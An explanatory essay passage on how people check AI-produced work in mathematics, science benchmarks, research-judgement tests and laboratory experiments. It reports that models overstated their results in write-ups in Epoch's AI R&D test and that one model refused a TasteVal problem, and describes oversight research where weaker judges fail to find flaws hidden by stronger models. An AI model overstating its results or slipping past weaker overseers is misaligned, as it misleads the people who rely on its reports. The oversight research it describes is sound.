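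If half of a set of manuscripts were right, about 69% of the ones this version of OSVerify accepted would be right. A stronger model should do better, but it can still miss errors, as happened in Liu's own work. Liu and two colleagues used AI to help prove a conjecture about the Manin constant, a number attached to certain curves. Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra found no error in an early draft in twelve rounds of checking. OSVerify then found one that affected the proof in three places.

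### The shortage of referees

If two specialists refereed each of OpenAI's 722 manuscripts, as a journal might arrange, that would take 1,444 reports. Checking First Proof's second batch took about a day and a half of expert time per solution, shared among two or three people. At that rate, checking OpenAI's manuscripts would take about 1,100 working days, or five years of one person's work.

This estimate is far too low for many of them. The First Proof problems had human proofs of at most eight pages, while some of the October manuscripts run to 170–200 pages. If each report took two weeks, the total would be about 14,400 working days, or roughly 65 years of full-time work. If a mathematician could write four such reports a year, the release would need 361 mathematicians for a year, all in the right fields.

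Assigning the same two referees to each whole family would reduce the number of assignments to 744. Lean proofs could save much of the remaining work, but referees would still have to compare the formal statement with the paper, look for earlier versions of the ideas and judge whether the result is interesting. Giving every family nine readers, as the unit-distance disproof had, would take 3,348 assignments.

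The work also differs from ordinary refereeing. AGMAI describes a long-standing norm that a paper's authors understand its argument and have verified it themselves. A referee then provides a second check. OpenAI credited the October manuscripts to itself, with no human authors, so a referee might be the first person to follow some of the proofs.

Mathematicians have little reason to take on this work if universities reward only new theorems. Thirty-two mathematicians met at Harvard later that month to discuss how the profession should adapt. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) recommends changing academic incentives as the relative value of different kinds of work changes. It also says some of its proposals are likely to increase the burden on faculty for a while.

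Others don't think mathematicians should do the work at all. The Association for Human Mathematics (AHM), founded in September to protect mathematics as a human endeavour, rejected OpenAI's claim that the release advanced the subject. AHM (2026) objected that mathematicians had not asked for the release and that OpenAI had ignored AGMAI's request to stop testing private models. It also urged mathematicians to stop working with the company. If many do, the shortage of referees will get worse.

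### Correct, original or important

A correct result may not be original or important. The Jacobian conjecture shows how quickly people can check correctness. It concerns when a polynomial transformation can be reversed by another polynomial transformation. In July 2026 Anthropic's Levent Alpöge announced a counterexample in three dimensions, found with Claude Fable 5. Within a day, other researchers had verified it in Isabelle, a proof checker similar to Lean. The counterexample disproves the conjecture in three or more dimensions, but Liu notes that experts mostly care about the two-dimensional case, which is still open.

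The experts who examined OpenAI's work on quantum Yang–Mills theory had to judge both the proof and how much it drew on earlier work. Physicists use this theory to describe the carriers of the strong nuclear force, which holds atomic nuclei together. Nobody had proved that the theory is mathematically well defined in four dimensions, three of space and one of time. OpenAI announced such a proof on October 26.

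Outsiders could not run the check themselves until November, when the Lean code became public alongside an outside assessment. Five experts accepted the proof, but Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026), in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier human work behind it. As with the sphere-packing result, the proof was valid but the account of where its ideas came from was incomplete. A proof checker cannot detect this problem because it tests only whether a theorem follows from its axioms.

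Judging the importance of the existence proof takes yet another kind of knowledge. The proof answers half of a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each. The other half is to prove that the theory has a *mass gap*, meaning that its lightest possible particle has a mass above zero. That half was still open in late November, according to *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* (Kagan-Kans, 2026). Physicists had also been making successful predictions with the theory for decades, so the proof may matter more to mathematics than to future experiments.

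### What a theorem means for encryption

Sometimes people need to know quickly what a theorem implies outside mathematics. On November 30, Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, with Lean proofs, that contained results found by an internal Claude model. A lattice is a regular pattern of points, here in a space with many dimensions. Lattice cryptography relies on problems about these patterns that are hard to solve, such as finding the lattice point closest to a given position. Governments and companies are adopting it because they expect it to withstand quantum computers, which could break much of today's encryption.

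The Record (2026) reports in *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* that one of the four papers describes a new attack, while the others support the security of some kinds of lattice systems. The attack is a quantum algorithm that solves certain problems about specially structured lattices in *quasi-polynomial* time, meaning that the number of steps grows faster than any fixed power of the problem's size *n*, such as *n*<sup>3</sup>, but much more slowly than an exponential such as 2<sup>*n*</sup>.

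This doesn't settle whether real systems are safe, because a theorem about how the number of steps grows can leave open whether anyone could break a key of a particular size. As an illustration, suppose an algorithm takes *n*<sup>log *n*</sup> steps, with the logarithm in base 2. When *n* is 1,024, the logarithm is 10, so the algorithm takes 1,024<sup>10</sup> steps, or about 10<sup>30</sup>. An exponential algorithm that takes 2<sup>*n*</sup> steps would need about 10<sup>308</sup>. Even with the faster algorithm, a machine that performed a billion billion steps per second would need tens of thousands of years.

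In *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography*, the Cryptography Incident Review Group (2026), a panel of cryptographers, found that the attack does not break ML-KEM or ML-DSA, the US standards for lattice-based encryption and digital signatures. The panel expected the attack to improve, and advised organisations to continue moving to encryption designed to resist quantum computers. The assessment is also dated November, so the panel must have begun work before the public saw the papers. On December 3 the US standards agency, NIST, announced that it had assessed the results and remained confident in its standards.

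Lean can confirm that the algorithm solves the problem in the theorem within the stated number of steps. The cryptographers had to compare that problem with the ones the standards rely on, and consider how far others might extend the attack. No proof checker can confirm the expectation that the attack will improve, because it is a forecast. Organisations that must now choose an encryption system therefore have to rely on the judgement of a few specialists.

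### Who chooses the problems and the checkers

In all these cases, a company chose both the problems and the release date. OpenAI's count of 4,000 attempts makes the selection easier to judge, but outsiders cannot test the same private model on another 4,000 problems.

Companies can also influence who does the checking. AGMAI exists because OpenAI initially approached some, but not all, of its nine members, although Hairer (2026), in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI*, insists that the group is independent. Its members receive no money from OpenAI and can say what they like in public as long as they keep confidences. These are good safeguards, and the group has used its freedom to criticise OpenAI's use of private models.

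Still, few people can do this work. Two of the nine mathematicians who verified the unit-distance disproof, Timothy Gowers and Melanie Matchett Wood, also belong to AGMAI. Another of the nine, Jacob Tsimerman, later received the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, and announced the same day that he was moving to OpenAI. When a company hires leading specialists, fewer people are left to check its work from outside, though Tsimerman's move is no reason to doubt the disproof, which eight others also verified.

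The results that people check are also a biased sample. Xie chose the 38 families for their prominence, OSVerify's 11 preprints each claimed progress on a central problem, and expert panels took up questions of wide interest. A manuscript that settles a minor question in a small field may contain the same kind of error, but it has far fewer possible readers, and they have less reason to check it.

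## Tests in other sciences, where experts write the answers

Tests in most sciences depend on answers written by experts. Whoever writes a question usually also supplies a short correct answer or a rubric, and a program or a model grades each attempt against it. If a chemist writes a question about an obscure reaction, perhaps a dozen other people could tell if the answer was wrong. The test can be no more reliable than the people who wrote and reviewed it, and this limit becomes serious once models know about as much as the question writers.

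Models quickly surpassed experts on GPQA, the multiple-choice science test that Yin and colleagues used in their training experiments. Experts with PhDs wrote its questions to be "Google-proof", meaning a web search would not be enough to answer them. Wang, Lin and colleagues report in *FrontierScience* that GPT-4 scored 39% when GPQA came out in November 2023, compared with an expert baseline of 70%, and that GPT-5.2 scored 92% two years later.

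The experts scored 70%, so they disagreed with the answer key on 30% of the questions. The score alone doesn't show how often the experts were wrong and how often the key was. The key is probably right on most of the questions where GPT-5.2 agrees with it, because a model is unlikely to pick the same wrong answer very often by chance. This evidence is limited because the questions had been public for two years when GPT-5.2 was tested, and a model that has seen the key in training will repeat the key's mistakes.

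### An audit of Humanity's Last Exam

*Humanity's Last Exam* was meant to be a test that stronger models would still fail. In July 2025 FutureHouse, a company that builds AI systems for searching the scientific literature, audited the exam's 321 text-only questions in chemistry and biology. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) describes how FutureHouse compared the official answers with published research, using a literature-searching agent called Crow and independent specialists. Peer-reviewed papers directly contradicted about 30% of the answers and supported about 50%. The other 20% depended on how a reader interpreted the question.

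One question was which noble gas was the rarest on Earth in 2002. The listed answer was oganesson, an artificial element of which physicists have made only a handful of atoms. FutureHouse objected that oganesson may not count as a noble gas, because it would probably be a solid and fairly reactive.

Some of these errors probably got through because the review was hurried. According to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, the exam's expert reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to fully check its accuracy.

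The organisers' selection method increased the share of wrong answers in the test. They kept only questions that the models of the day got wrong, and a model that gave the true answer to a question with a wrong answer key was also marked wrong. Suppose contributors submit 1,000 questions and 50 have wrong keys. If the models correctly answer 80% of the 950 sound questions, the organisers discard 760 and keep 190. They also keep nearly all of the 50 faulty questions. The finished test then has about 240 questions, and about 21% of them have wrong keys, compared with 5% of those submitted.

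The exam's makers responded by checking a sample themselves, and revised their paper to report an error rate of about 18%. The rate depended on how many experts had to object. It rose to 25%, close to FutureHouse's figure, if one dissenting expert was enough to count a question as disputed. Neither the 25% nor FutureHouse's figure is exactly the share of false answers, because a published paper can be wrong, and so can a single expert who disagrees with the answer key.

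FutureHouse also released HLE Bio/Chem Gold, a smaller, vetted set of questions. Its answers are more likely to be correct, but vetting against the literature favours questions that the literature already answers clearly. Questions that rely on unpublished knowledge, or on knowing that a published result is mistaken, are the closest to the edge of expert knowledge, and they would have trouble passing this vetting.

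### A perfect model with an imperfect key

Suppose a test has 100 questions and 18 of its official answers are wrong. A model that answers every question correctly would match the key on only the other 82, so it would score 82%.

A worse model can beat it. Imagine a model that gets 78 of the 82 sound questions right and, having learned from the same textbooks as the authors, repeats their mistake on 10 of the other 18:

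| | Matches on 82 sound answers | Matches on 18 wrong answers | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect model | 82 | 0 | 82% |
| Model that shares the authors' mistakes | 78 | 10 | 88% |

So a model that rises from 82% to 88% on this test may have become less accurate. This hardly matters when the best models score 20%, because improvements on the sound questions outweigh the effect. But when models score close to the limit, the organisers have to find out which of the test's answers are wrong before they can say which model is best.

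The errors that FutureHouse found would have a limited effect on scores for *Humanity's Last Exam* as a whole. If 29% of the 321 audited answers were wrong and every other answer was right, about 93 of the 2,500 questions would be marked against a wrong answer, and a perfect model could still score about 96%. But the audit did not cover the other 2,179 questions, and a perfect model's score on chemistry and biology alone would be much lower.

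### Olympiad questions and research tasks

OpenAI built FrontierScience as a successor to tests like GPQA. It has two parts, which have different kinds of answer. Wang and colleagues recruited olympiad medallists and coaches to write one part and working scientists to write the other.

| | Olympiad | Research |
|---|---|---|
| Authors | 42 medallists and national coaches | 45 doctoral candidates, postdocs and professors |
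| Questions in the public set | 100 | 60 |
| Answer | A number, an expression or a short phrase | A worked solution |
| Grading | Comparison with the key | A 10-point rubric, with 7 points needed to pass |
| GPT-5.2's score on release | 77% | 25% |

At least one independent expert reviewed each olympiad question, and at least two reviewed each research task. If an author and a reviewer could not agree on a question, they discarded it. This is much stricter than spending a few minutes reviewing each question. However, the authors also dropped or rewrote questions that OpenAI's own models answered well, so the selection effect described above applies here too.

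Several stronger models have come out since GPT-5.2 was released in December 2025, so both scores are out of date as measures of what AI can do. The gap between them is still worth explaining because it is far too large to be due to chance, even with only 60 research tasks.

Much of the gap surely comes from difficulty. An olympiad question gives the solver every quantity needed, while a research task should take a PhD-level scientist at least three to five hours. But the pass mark also widens the gap. Suppose a rubric has ten one-point items and a model has a 55% chance of earning each, independently of the others. It would average 5.5 points but reach 7 only about 27% of the time. A model with a 25% pass rate could therefore be earning more than half the points on a typical task. Real rubric items are not independent, so the true relationship will differ, but it would be useful to publish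 average points alongside the pass rate.

A good answer can also fail under a rubric that requires particular intermediate steps, such as writing down a certain equation. If four of the ten points are for steps specific to the rubric author's method, someone who reaches the right conclusion by another valid method can earn at most six and fails. First Proof's referees could pass a proof that looked nothing like the human one, but a model judge applying a rubric has little freedom to do so.

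GPT-5 judged the answers in FrontierScience, including its own. Wang and colleagues report that model judges and people did not meaningfully differ when they applied the rubrics. This is good evidence that GPT-5 applies a rubric much as a person would, but not that the rubric is right, because the people used the same one. Wang and colleagues call the rubrics experimental and expect even an ideal model to fall further short of 100% on the research tasks than on the olympiad questions.

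Specialists could separate difficulty from grading directly by reading the failed answers without the rubric and counting how many were sound. A test called CritPt offers some indirect evidence. More than 50 physicists wrote its 71 challenges from their own research and gave each one a final answer that a program can check. GPT-5 solved only about one in twenty of them in 2025. Because the scoring used no rubric or model judge, research tasks were evidently very hard for models of that generation. I therefore think most of FrontierScience's gap is due to difficulty, but I am less sure how much is due to grading.

 

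If a program must check every answer, however, it is harder to test realistic work, because the more closely a task resembles research, the less likely it is to have one short answer. Liu, Ho and colleagues argue in *LifeSciBench* that most biology tests ask narrow knowledge questions, while real work in the life sciences is often ambiguous. They had experts write 750 tasks that are closer to such work.

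### Agreeing with researchers about proposals

In *TASTE* (August 2026), Baig, Joren and Benton tested whether models can judge proposals for AI safety research, before there are any results to check. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 proposals from 45 prompts. Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience then scored the proposals from 1 to 5.

At first, when one researcher preferred proposal A to proposal B, another shared that preference only 53% of the time, barely more often than chance. Baig and colleagues then had pairs of researchers discuss their disagreements and revise their scores. When a researcher was strongly confident in a revised judgement, agreement with the researchers outside the discussion rose to 68%.

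The finished test contains 92 pairs of proposals. For each pair, one strongly confident researcher had scored the proposals at least two points apart, and that researcher's preference counts as the correct answer. Other researchers' scores matched these answers an estimated 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched them 60% of the time. No other model was clearly better than chance, and the lowest scored about 41%.

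The 77% measures how often experts agree with each other, which limits what any score on this test can mean. Suppose one proposal in each pair really is better, and that each researcher independently spots it with probability *q*. Two researchers agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

*q*<sup>2</sup> + (1 − *q*)<sup>2</sup> = 0.77

which gives a *q* of about 0.87. On these assumptions the key itself is wrong 13% of the time, and a model with perfect judgement would score 87%. If the researchers share a fashion for certain topics, their errors are not independent and the key could be worse than that.

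They also had less time than a funding panel would normally want. Each researcher read 15 proposals in 90 minutes and spent another hour discussing them, or about ten minutes per proposal in all.

Some of the models' errors would be errors even if the answer key were wrong. Swapping the order of the two proposals changed some models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. The models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered its prompt, despite instructions not to focus on this. When Baig and colleagues removed the prompt, accuracy on pairs that shared a prompt rose by 17 points, but there were only 18 such pairs.

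### Choosing experiments and measuring what they achieve

Two months later, in October 2026, *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested research judgement in a very different way, with a very different result. It gave models eight open-ended problems in AI research, such as choosing data for training a language model. The models had to decide which experiments to run and what to conclude from them.

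To avoid also measuring programming skill, Jaffe and Sherburn split the work between two models. The model under test described an experiment in words, and a second model, always Claude Opus 4.8, wrote the code, ran it and reported the result. The first model then planned the next experiment. Each attempt could use one Nvidia H100 processor for up to 40 hours.

They also recruited 24 people with relevant research experience, at least two for each problem, who did their work through the same coding model with the same budget. The best human attempt at each problem became the standard. If the expert needed all 40 hours to reach a score that a model first reached after 20, the model's *compute multiplier* was 40/20, or 2.

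Claude Opus 5.5 had an average multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. The interval is wide because results varied greatly between problems and there were only eight problems (seven for Opus 5.5, which refused one). The comparison was with the best expert on each problem, so the average expert would have done worse. An Opus 5.5 run cost $282 on average, while a human run cost $9,123, mostly for the experts' salaries.

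People still did some things better. The strongest experts first measured how much a score varied when they repeated the same experiment, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment, so it was more likely to mistake a lucky score for a real improvement.

The models also invented little. Jaffe and Sherburn had a model compare 540 submissions with the existing literature. Most of the better ones combined known components in a new way, and some changed a component, but none contained a new component, and neither did the human submissions. This may reflect what anyone can do in 40 hours of computing more than a difference between models and people.

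### Why the two tests disagree

A difference between models can't explain the conflict, because Claude Opus 5 was tested on both benchmarks. It did no better than chance on TASTE, but its average multiplier on four TasteVal problems was 1.12, about level with the best experts.

The most obvious difference between TASTE and TasteVal is what counts as a right answer. TASTE scores agreement with researchers' opinions, so a model with better judgement than the researchers would lose a point every time it disagreed with them, just as a model with worse judgement would. In TasteVal, an experiment that the experts would have advised against still earns a good score if the result is good.

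Stopping there would be too generous to the models, though, because TasteVal also lets them learn as they go. If a model's first idea scores poorly, it can try another. TASTE gives a model one look at two documents and no feedback. TasteVal also supplies the problems, whereas much of what makes a proposal good is the choice of problem. Jaffe and Sherburn say that they do not measure that choice, and that they designed their tasks to be easy to check, usually in under ten minutes.

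One of their experiments suggests how much it helps to have a score to work with. On four of the problems, they told the models that a hidden score existed, but didn't explain how it worked or show them any scores during the run. Opus 5's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With only four problems, the drop could be due to chance, and the comparison was unfair to the model because the experts had been able to see the scores as they worked. Still, researchers much more often have to invent a measure of progress than receive one.

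Two tests from November 2026 suggest the same division between choosing a question and working on it. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) compared AI proposals with the published work of a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies but mostly failed to pick better questions. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gave models the literature up to 2025 and compared more than 90,000 of their proposals with what researchers in the same fields published in 2026. The models matched the researchers' broad directions but fell far behind on concrete approaches.

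*IdeaTaste* replaces ten raters' opinions with the behaviour of whole fields, which is harder to dismiss as noise. But it still rewards a model for resembling people, so a proposal that would have worked better than anything published in 2026 would score badly because nobody had tried it.

Running both proposals in each TASTE pair would settle more, but it would take months of work per pair, and somebody would still have to judge which result mattered more.

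### Inventing a method and finishing a study

The research group Epoch AI tested invention more directly in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026). It picked a recently published training method, in which a model teaches itself from its own earlier mistakes, and asked models that had never seen the paper to discover something as good. The models could run experiments costing thousands of dollars, and Epoch measured how much of the published method's improvement they achieved.

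GPT-5.6 Sol had the best result, closing 15% of the gap between ordinary training and the human method. Claude Fable 5 closed 2%. If ordinary training scored 50 on a test and the human method scored 60, closing 15% of the gap would mean scoring 51.5. The models overstated their results in their write-ups, which would have been a serious problem for a reader who had no measurements to check them against.

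This is compatible with TasteVal, because a model can tune and combine known techniques faster than an expert and still fail to find a new one. But the test used a single method, and a model might have done better on another. The comparison is also slightly unfair, because the researchers who found the method presumably chose a problem they had a promising idea for, while the models could not choose their problem.

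In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) had experts judge finished work instead of writing answers in advance. They gave AI agents two research questions from studies that people had completed but not yet published. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the original researchers rejected both results. These researchers were exceptionally well informed, having just done the same studies, though they may also have favoured their own approach. Two studies are too few to estimate how often agents succeed or fail.

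### Judges who know less than the answerer

All of these tests need a judge who knows at least as much about the question as the model does, or a measurement that can replace one. Such judges will become harder to find as models improve, so researchers have tried to make the verdicts of judges who know less than the model more reliable.

One approach is debate. In a 2024 experiment, Akbir Khan and colleagues asked judges questions about stories they could not read. Two copies of a stronger model, which could read the story, argued for opposite answers and quoted passages in support. Human judges picked the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% without help. Weaker language models acting as judges improved from 48% to 76%.

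This is encouraging, but the judges lacked only the text, and a quotation could supply the part they needed. In a dispute over what causes Alzheimer's disease, by contrast, both sides can quote genuine papers, and the judge's difficulty is knowing how much weight to give each one. Collins and Thorne's gravitational-wave physicists dismissed a professionally written attack on their detectors for reasons that were not in the paper, and a debate between two well-read models might not have revealed them.

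Another approach is to train a strong model on a weaker one's judgements and hope that it learns the task without learning the mistakes. Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI tried this in 2023 with GPT-4, using labels from a model about as capable as GPT-2. On language tasks, GPT-4 performed far better than the weaker model and close to the level of GPT-3.5. It presumably knew how to do the tasks already, and the poor labels were enough to show it which task to do. Nobody knows whether this would work on questions where the stronger model has no settled knowledge.

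In 2025, Joshua Engels and colleagues got more sobering results when they had weaker models oversee stronger ones in several games. They rated both sides on the Elo scale used in chess, where a player rated 400 points below an opponent can expect to score about one point in eleven. With that gap, the overseer succeeded 52% of the time in debates but only 10% of the time when it had to find a flaw deliberately hidden in code. The success rates fell further as the stronger models improved.

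Each of these experiments needed questions with known answers, so that the researchers could tell when the weaker judge had been fooled. A rubric provides some of the same help. It lets GPT-5 grade an answer by the stronger GPT-5.2, but someone who understands the problem has to write the rubric first. For a question that nobody has answered, the nearest equivalent is an experiment whose result holds regardless of what the model or the judge concludes.

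## Laboratory experiments and surveys of working scientists

Experiments can check answers that experts know too little to judge, and can contradict a theory that every expert believes. A chemist who wants to know whether a catalyst survives at 300 °C can heat it to that temperature, and a persuasive argument that it will survive doesn't change the result.

In most practical respects, though, experiments are a worse checker than Lean:

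| | Proof check in Lean | Test of whether a protein binds to a target | Phase 3 drug trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Main cost** | Computer time | Materials and laboratory time | Often tens of millions of dollars |
| **Delay** | Seconds to hours | Weeks | Years |
| **Random error** | Almost none | Some | Enough to require many patients |
| **What a pass means** | The statement follows from the axioms | The protein binds under the test's conditions | The drug helped patients like those in the trial |

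A failed proof check also shows which step failed, but a failed experiment is harder to interpret because it tests the idea together with the equipment, the materials and the experimenter's skill. The British laboratories whose TEA lasers did not work in 1971 could not tell from the failure that an electrical lead was too long.

### Testing 100 hypotheses

Suppose a model proposes 100 genes that might affect a disease, and five of them do. A laboratory's assay, or standard test, detects 80% of real effects but also gives a positive result for 5% of genes with no effect. It will give positive results for four of the five genes that affect the disease and about five that don't. Slightly fewer than half of the positive results are therefore right, by the same base-rate arithmetic that applies to any checker.

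The laboratory can repeat the test on those nine genes. About three of the real ones will pass again, and probably none of the false ones, so a gene that passes twice has about a 93% chance of being real. However, the laboratory will have missed nearly two of the five real genes.

Repeating the test helps this much only if the errors are independent. A contaminated batch of cells could produce the same false result both times, so confirmation by another laboratory with its own materials is stronger evidence than a second run in the same laboratory.

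If the model had chosen better, so that ten of its 100 genes were real, the first round would have found eight real genes and given four or five false positives. A positive result would then have been right about 64% of the time. Better hypotheses therefore produce more discoveries from the same number of tests and make each positive result more likely to be right.

### Protein structure: a database and a blind contest

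Protein structure prediction is probably AI's greatest success in an experimental science. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what the protein can do. The task is to predict the shape from the order of the amino acids.

Biologists had spent decades measuring protein shapes and depositing them in a free public archive, the Protein Data Bank, which held about 170,000 structures by 2020. They had also set up CASP, a blind contest held every two years since 1994. The organisers collect proteins whose shapes experimenters have measured or will soon measure but have not yet published. Entrants see only each protein's amino acid sequence, and independent assessors compare their predictions with the measured shapes.

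Like First Proof, CASP uses unpublished answers, but its main score comes from measured distances instead of referees' opinions. The score, from 0 to 100, is roughly the percentage of the protein chain that a prediction places close to the correct position. In 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 reached a median of 92.4, and the organisers regarded a score of about 90 as comparable to experimental results.

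The experiments that determined protein structures were as slow as any others in biology, but people had already done them. AlphaFold's developers could therefore check its predictions against the stored structures during training without new laboratory work.

To predict a protein's structure, AlphaFold compares the protein with related ones from other species, because amino acids that touch each other tend to change together during evolution. Jumper and colleagues (2021) report in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* that accuracy fell substantially when fewer than about 30 related sequences were available.

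Most questions at the edge of expert knowledge lack a dataset like the Protein Data Bank. There is no archive of 170,000 correctly explained diseases from which a model could learn to explain Alzheimer's. Even for proteins, a doctor can't tell from a correct shape whether a drug that binds to the protein will help a patient.

### A robot laboratory and 41 disputed materials

*An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials*, published by Szymanski and colleagues in November 2023, describes the A-Lab in Berkeley, California. The lab tried to make 58 inorganic compounds that calculations had predicted to be stable. Software proposed recipes based on the existing literature, and robots mixed and heated the powders. An X-ray machine then measured each product, and other software interpreted the measurement. If a recipe failed, the system could try another. In 17 days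 it tested 355 recipes and, by the team's account, made 41 of the compounds.

Other chemists disputed what the A-Lab's robots had made. To identify a powder, chemists scatter X-rays off it and compare the resulting pattern of peaks with the patterns that different crystal structures would give. In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, Leeman and colleagues (2024) reviewed the A-Lab's measurements and concluded that it had discovered no new materials. They argued that about two-thirds of the claimed successes were probably already known, disordered versions of the targets.

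A calculation may predict a crystal in which magnesium and iron atoms occupy separate, regularly arranged positions. A crystal in which the two metals share those positions at random has the same composition and can give a very similar X-ray pattern, but it may be a compound that somebody made decades ago. The calculations had not allowed for this disorder, so software looking for the predicted structure could easily accept the disordered one. In the terms used for training, this was a systematic false acceptance, and running more experiments would have repeated it.

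Gerbrand Ceder, who led the A-Lab project, accepted that a person could analyse the patterns better, but defended the work as a demonstration of what an autonomous laboratory could do. The critics' analysis has since passed peer review, and it makes the original count of 41 new materials a poor measure of what AI can discover. The project did show that robots could run hundreds of syntheses with little help.

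Laboratory automation still covers a narrow range of experiments. *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* (Hall, 2026) quotes James Zou, a Stanford data scientist who builds AI systems for research. Zou said that automated laboratories are limited to "mostly some chemistry experiments," that animal experiments are much harder to automate, and that the laboratories can be prohibitively expensive.

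### Proteins that bind

In August 2026, Anthropic reported an experiment whose result was easier to interpret. Claude Opus 4.8 and a preview version of Claude Mythos designed 1,320 candidate *binders* for 15 targets. A binder is a small protein that attaches tightly to a chosen target, which is how many drugs work. According to eWeek's *Anthropic Says Claude Designed Protein Binders Validated in Lab Tests* (2026), the models succeeded on 14 of the 15 targets. Enterprise DNA (2026) reports 354 confirmed binders, about 27% of the designs.

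The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders* reports that Anthropic considers a success rate of 10–15% typical in the field. The comparison is rough because some targets are much easier than others. But a laboratory with limited capacity needs a higher success rate, as the example of 100 genes illustrates.

People at Anthropic wrote a long prompt, and two outside companies, Adaptyv Bio and Twist Bioscience, made and tested the proteins. Their results are much better evidence than a company's tests of its own designs, even though they were working with Anthropic. Adaptyv also published the sequences and measurements in an open database, so another laboratory can order the same proteins and repeat the tests.

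According to Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design*, most recent discoveries made with AI have been in areas where checking is relatively fast. Binding is one of the faster things to check in biology, but it still takes weeks. Finding out whether a binder is safe and treats a disease requires animal studies and clinical trials, which Anthropic did not attempt.

### The repeats that an agent noticed

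On September 23, 2026, Anthropic announced a less complete but more ambitious result, the first from its new biology laboratory. In *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026), the company describes the work as autonomous, "with only high-level direction from our scientists."

The search concerned reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. Bacteria often use them to defend against viruses, and biologists have turned some into laboratory tools. Researchers usually search large DNA databases with programs that look for features chosen in advance. Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues point out in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays* that such programs miss unusual features nobody thought to specify. An expert might notice these features but can't read through billions of sequences. Yoon and colleagues wanted to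 know whether a language model could find them.

Constantin (2026), in *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown*, reports that the search took 21.5 hours and 949 agent sessions, all running Claude Mythos 5. One agent planned and ran each task while another reviewed it. One agent found the repeats when it looked at the raw DNA next to an unusual enzyme, and it reported seeing them "by eye". Before writing up the find, the agent counted the repeats, checked whether any known system matched, and looked for earlier papers on the pattern.

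The work divided as follows:

| Step | Who did it |
|---|---|
| Deciding to look for new reverse transcriptase systems among 1.9 billion protein clusters | People |
| Finding about 200,000 clusters of the enzyme and scoring 3,564 candidate families of partner genes | Claude |
| Noticing the repeats and writing 19 reports on promising systems | Claude |
| Reviewing the reports | People |
| Running the laboratory experiments | People |

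The system, which the team named ART, occurs in viruses that infect bacteria. It consists of a reverse transcriptase, a neighbouring gene whose role is unknown, and a row of 3 to 21 repeats, each about 200 DNA letters long. The row resembles the one in CRISPR, a bacterial defence system that scientists turned into a gene-editing tool. In CRISPR, the row stores short guide sequences that direct an enzyme to its target.

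In the experiments, the viruses' repeats produced a set of separate short RNAs. In published data from one virus, these made up as much as 8% of the viral RNA fifteen minutes after infection. A cell is unlikely to contain that much of them by accident, so the repeats probably have a function. But the team has not shown that the enzyme is active or that it acts on these RNAs, and nobody has shown that ART can edit anything.

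Anthropic ran the laboratory tests itself. Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026) noted in mid-October that outside experts had not yet checked the preprint. Anyone with the viral sequences can confirm that the repeats exist by counting them. No independent laboratory had confirmed a function for them, because nobody had yet proposed and tested one.

Whether this counts as a discovery depends on what the word means. *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, describes a widely shared post in which one biologist argued that finding a strange cluster of genes and repeats is often the easy part, and that the real discovery is working out what it does. The history of CRISPR supports the biologist. Researchers first described its repeats in 1987, but did not show that they help bacteria resist viruses until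 2007, or that the system could cut DNA at a chosen place until 2012. Still, the later work depended on someone noticing the repeats. Feng Zhang, a pioneer of CRISPR editing, called the new work "genuinely intriguing."

Claude may not have been the first to find the pattern, either. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, of the University of Copenhagen, said his unpublished doctoral research described the same one. He had kept drafts and analyses in a private Claude account, and wondered whether Anthropic's team had learned from his conversations. Anthropic denies this. Mestre does not accuse the company of deliberately taking his work, and says he cannot show that it did. He thinks it more likely that the search relied on more existing knowledge and human direction than the word "autonomous" suggests.

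Outsiders cannot compare the two pieces of work while one is unpublished. If Mestre is right, his research weakens the claim that Claude found something new but strengthens the case that the pattern is real, because a human expert had independently picked it out as interesting. The same problem arose with OpenAI's mathematics, where some researchers suspected that ideas had come from their unpublished work.

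### Learning from sparse, delayed and noisy results

Experiments can confirm an AI system's findings, but it is less clear whether they can also make the next model better at science. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik and colleagues, 2026) reviews systems that propose a hypothesis, help to test it, and revise it in light of the result. Laboratories have confirmed findings from several of these systems, but the review describes the evidence for the full cycle as still often anecdotal. It attributes this to sparse, delayed and noisy feedback.

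Feedback is *sparse* when there are few results. When DeepSeek trained its model on mathematics and code, it scored 512 attempts in each of 10,400 training steps, or about five million attempts in total. Anthropic's campaign was large for protein design, but its 1,320 binders would be enough for fewer than three such steps.

Delayed feedback is a separate problem, because in this kind of training each step depends on the one before. If every round of laboratory tests took two weeks, 10,400 rounds would take 400 years, however many tests the laboratory ran at once in each round. Delay also makes it harder to know which decisions to reinforce. A model might make fifty decisions during a six-month project, and a single disappointing result at the end would not show which were bad.

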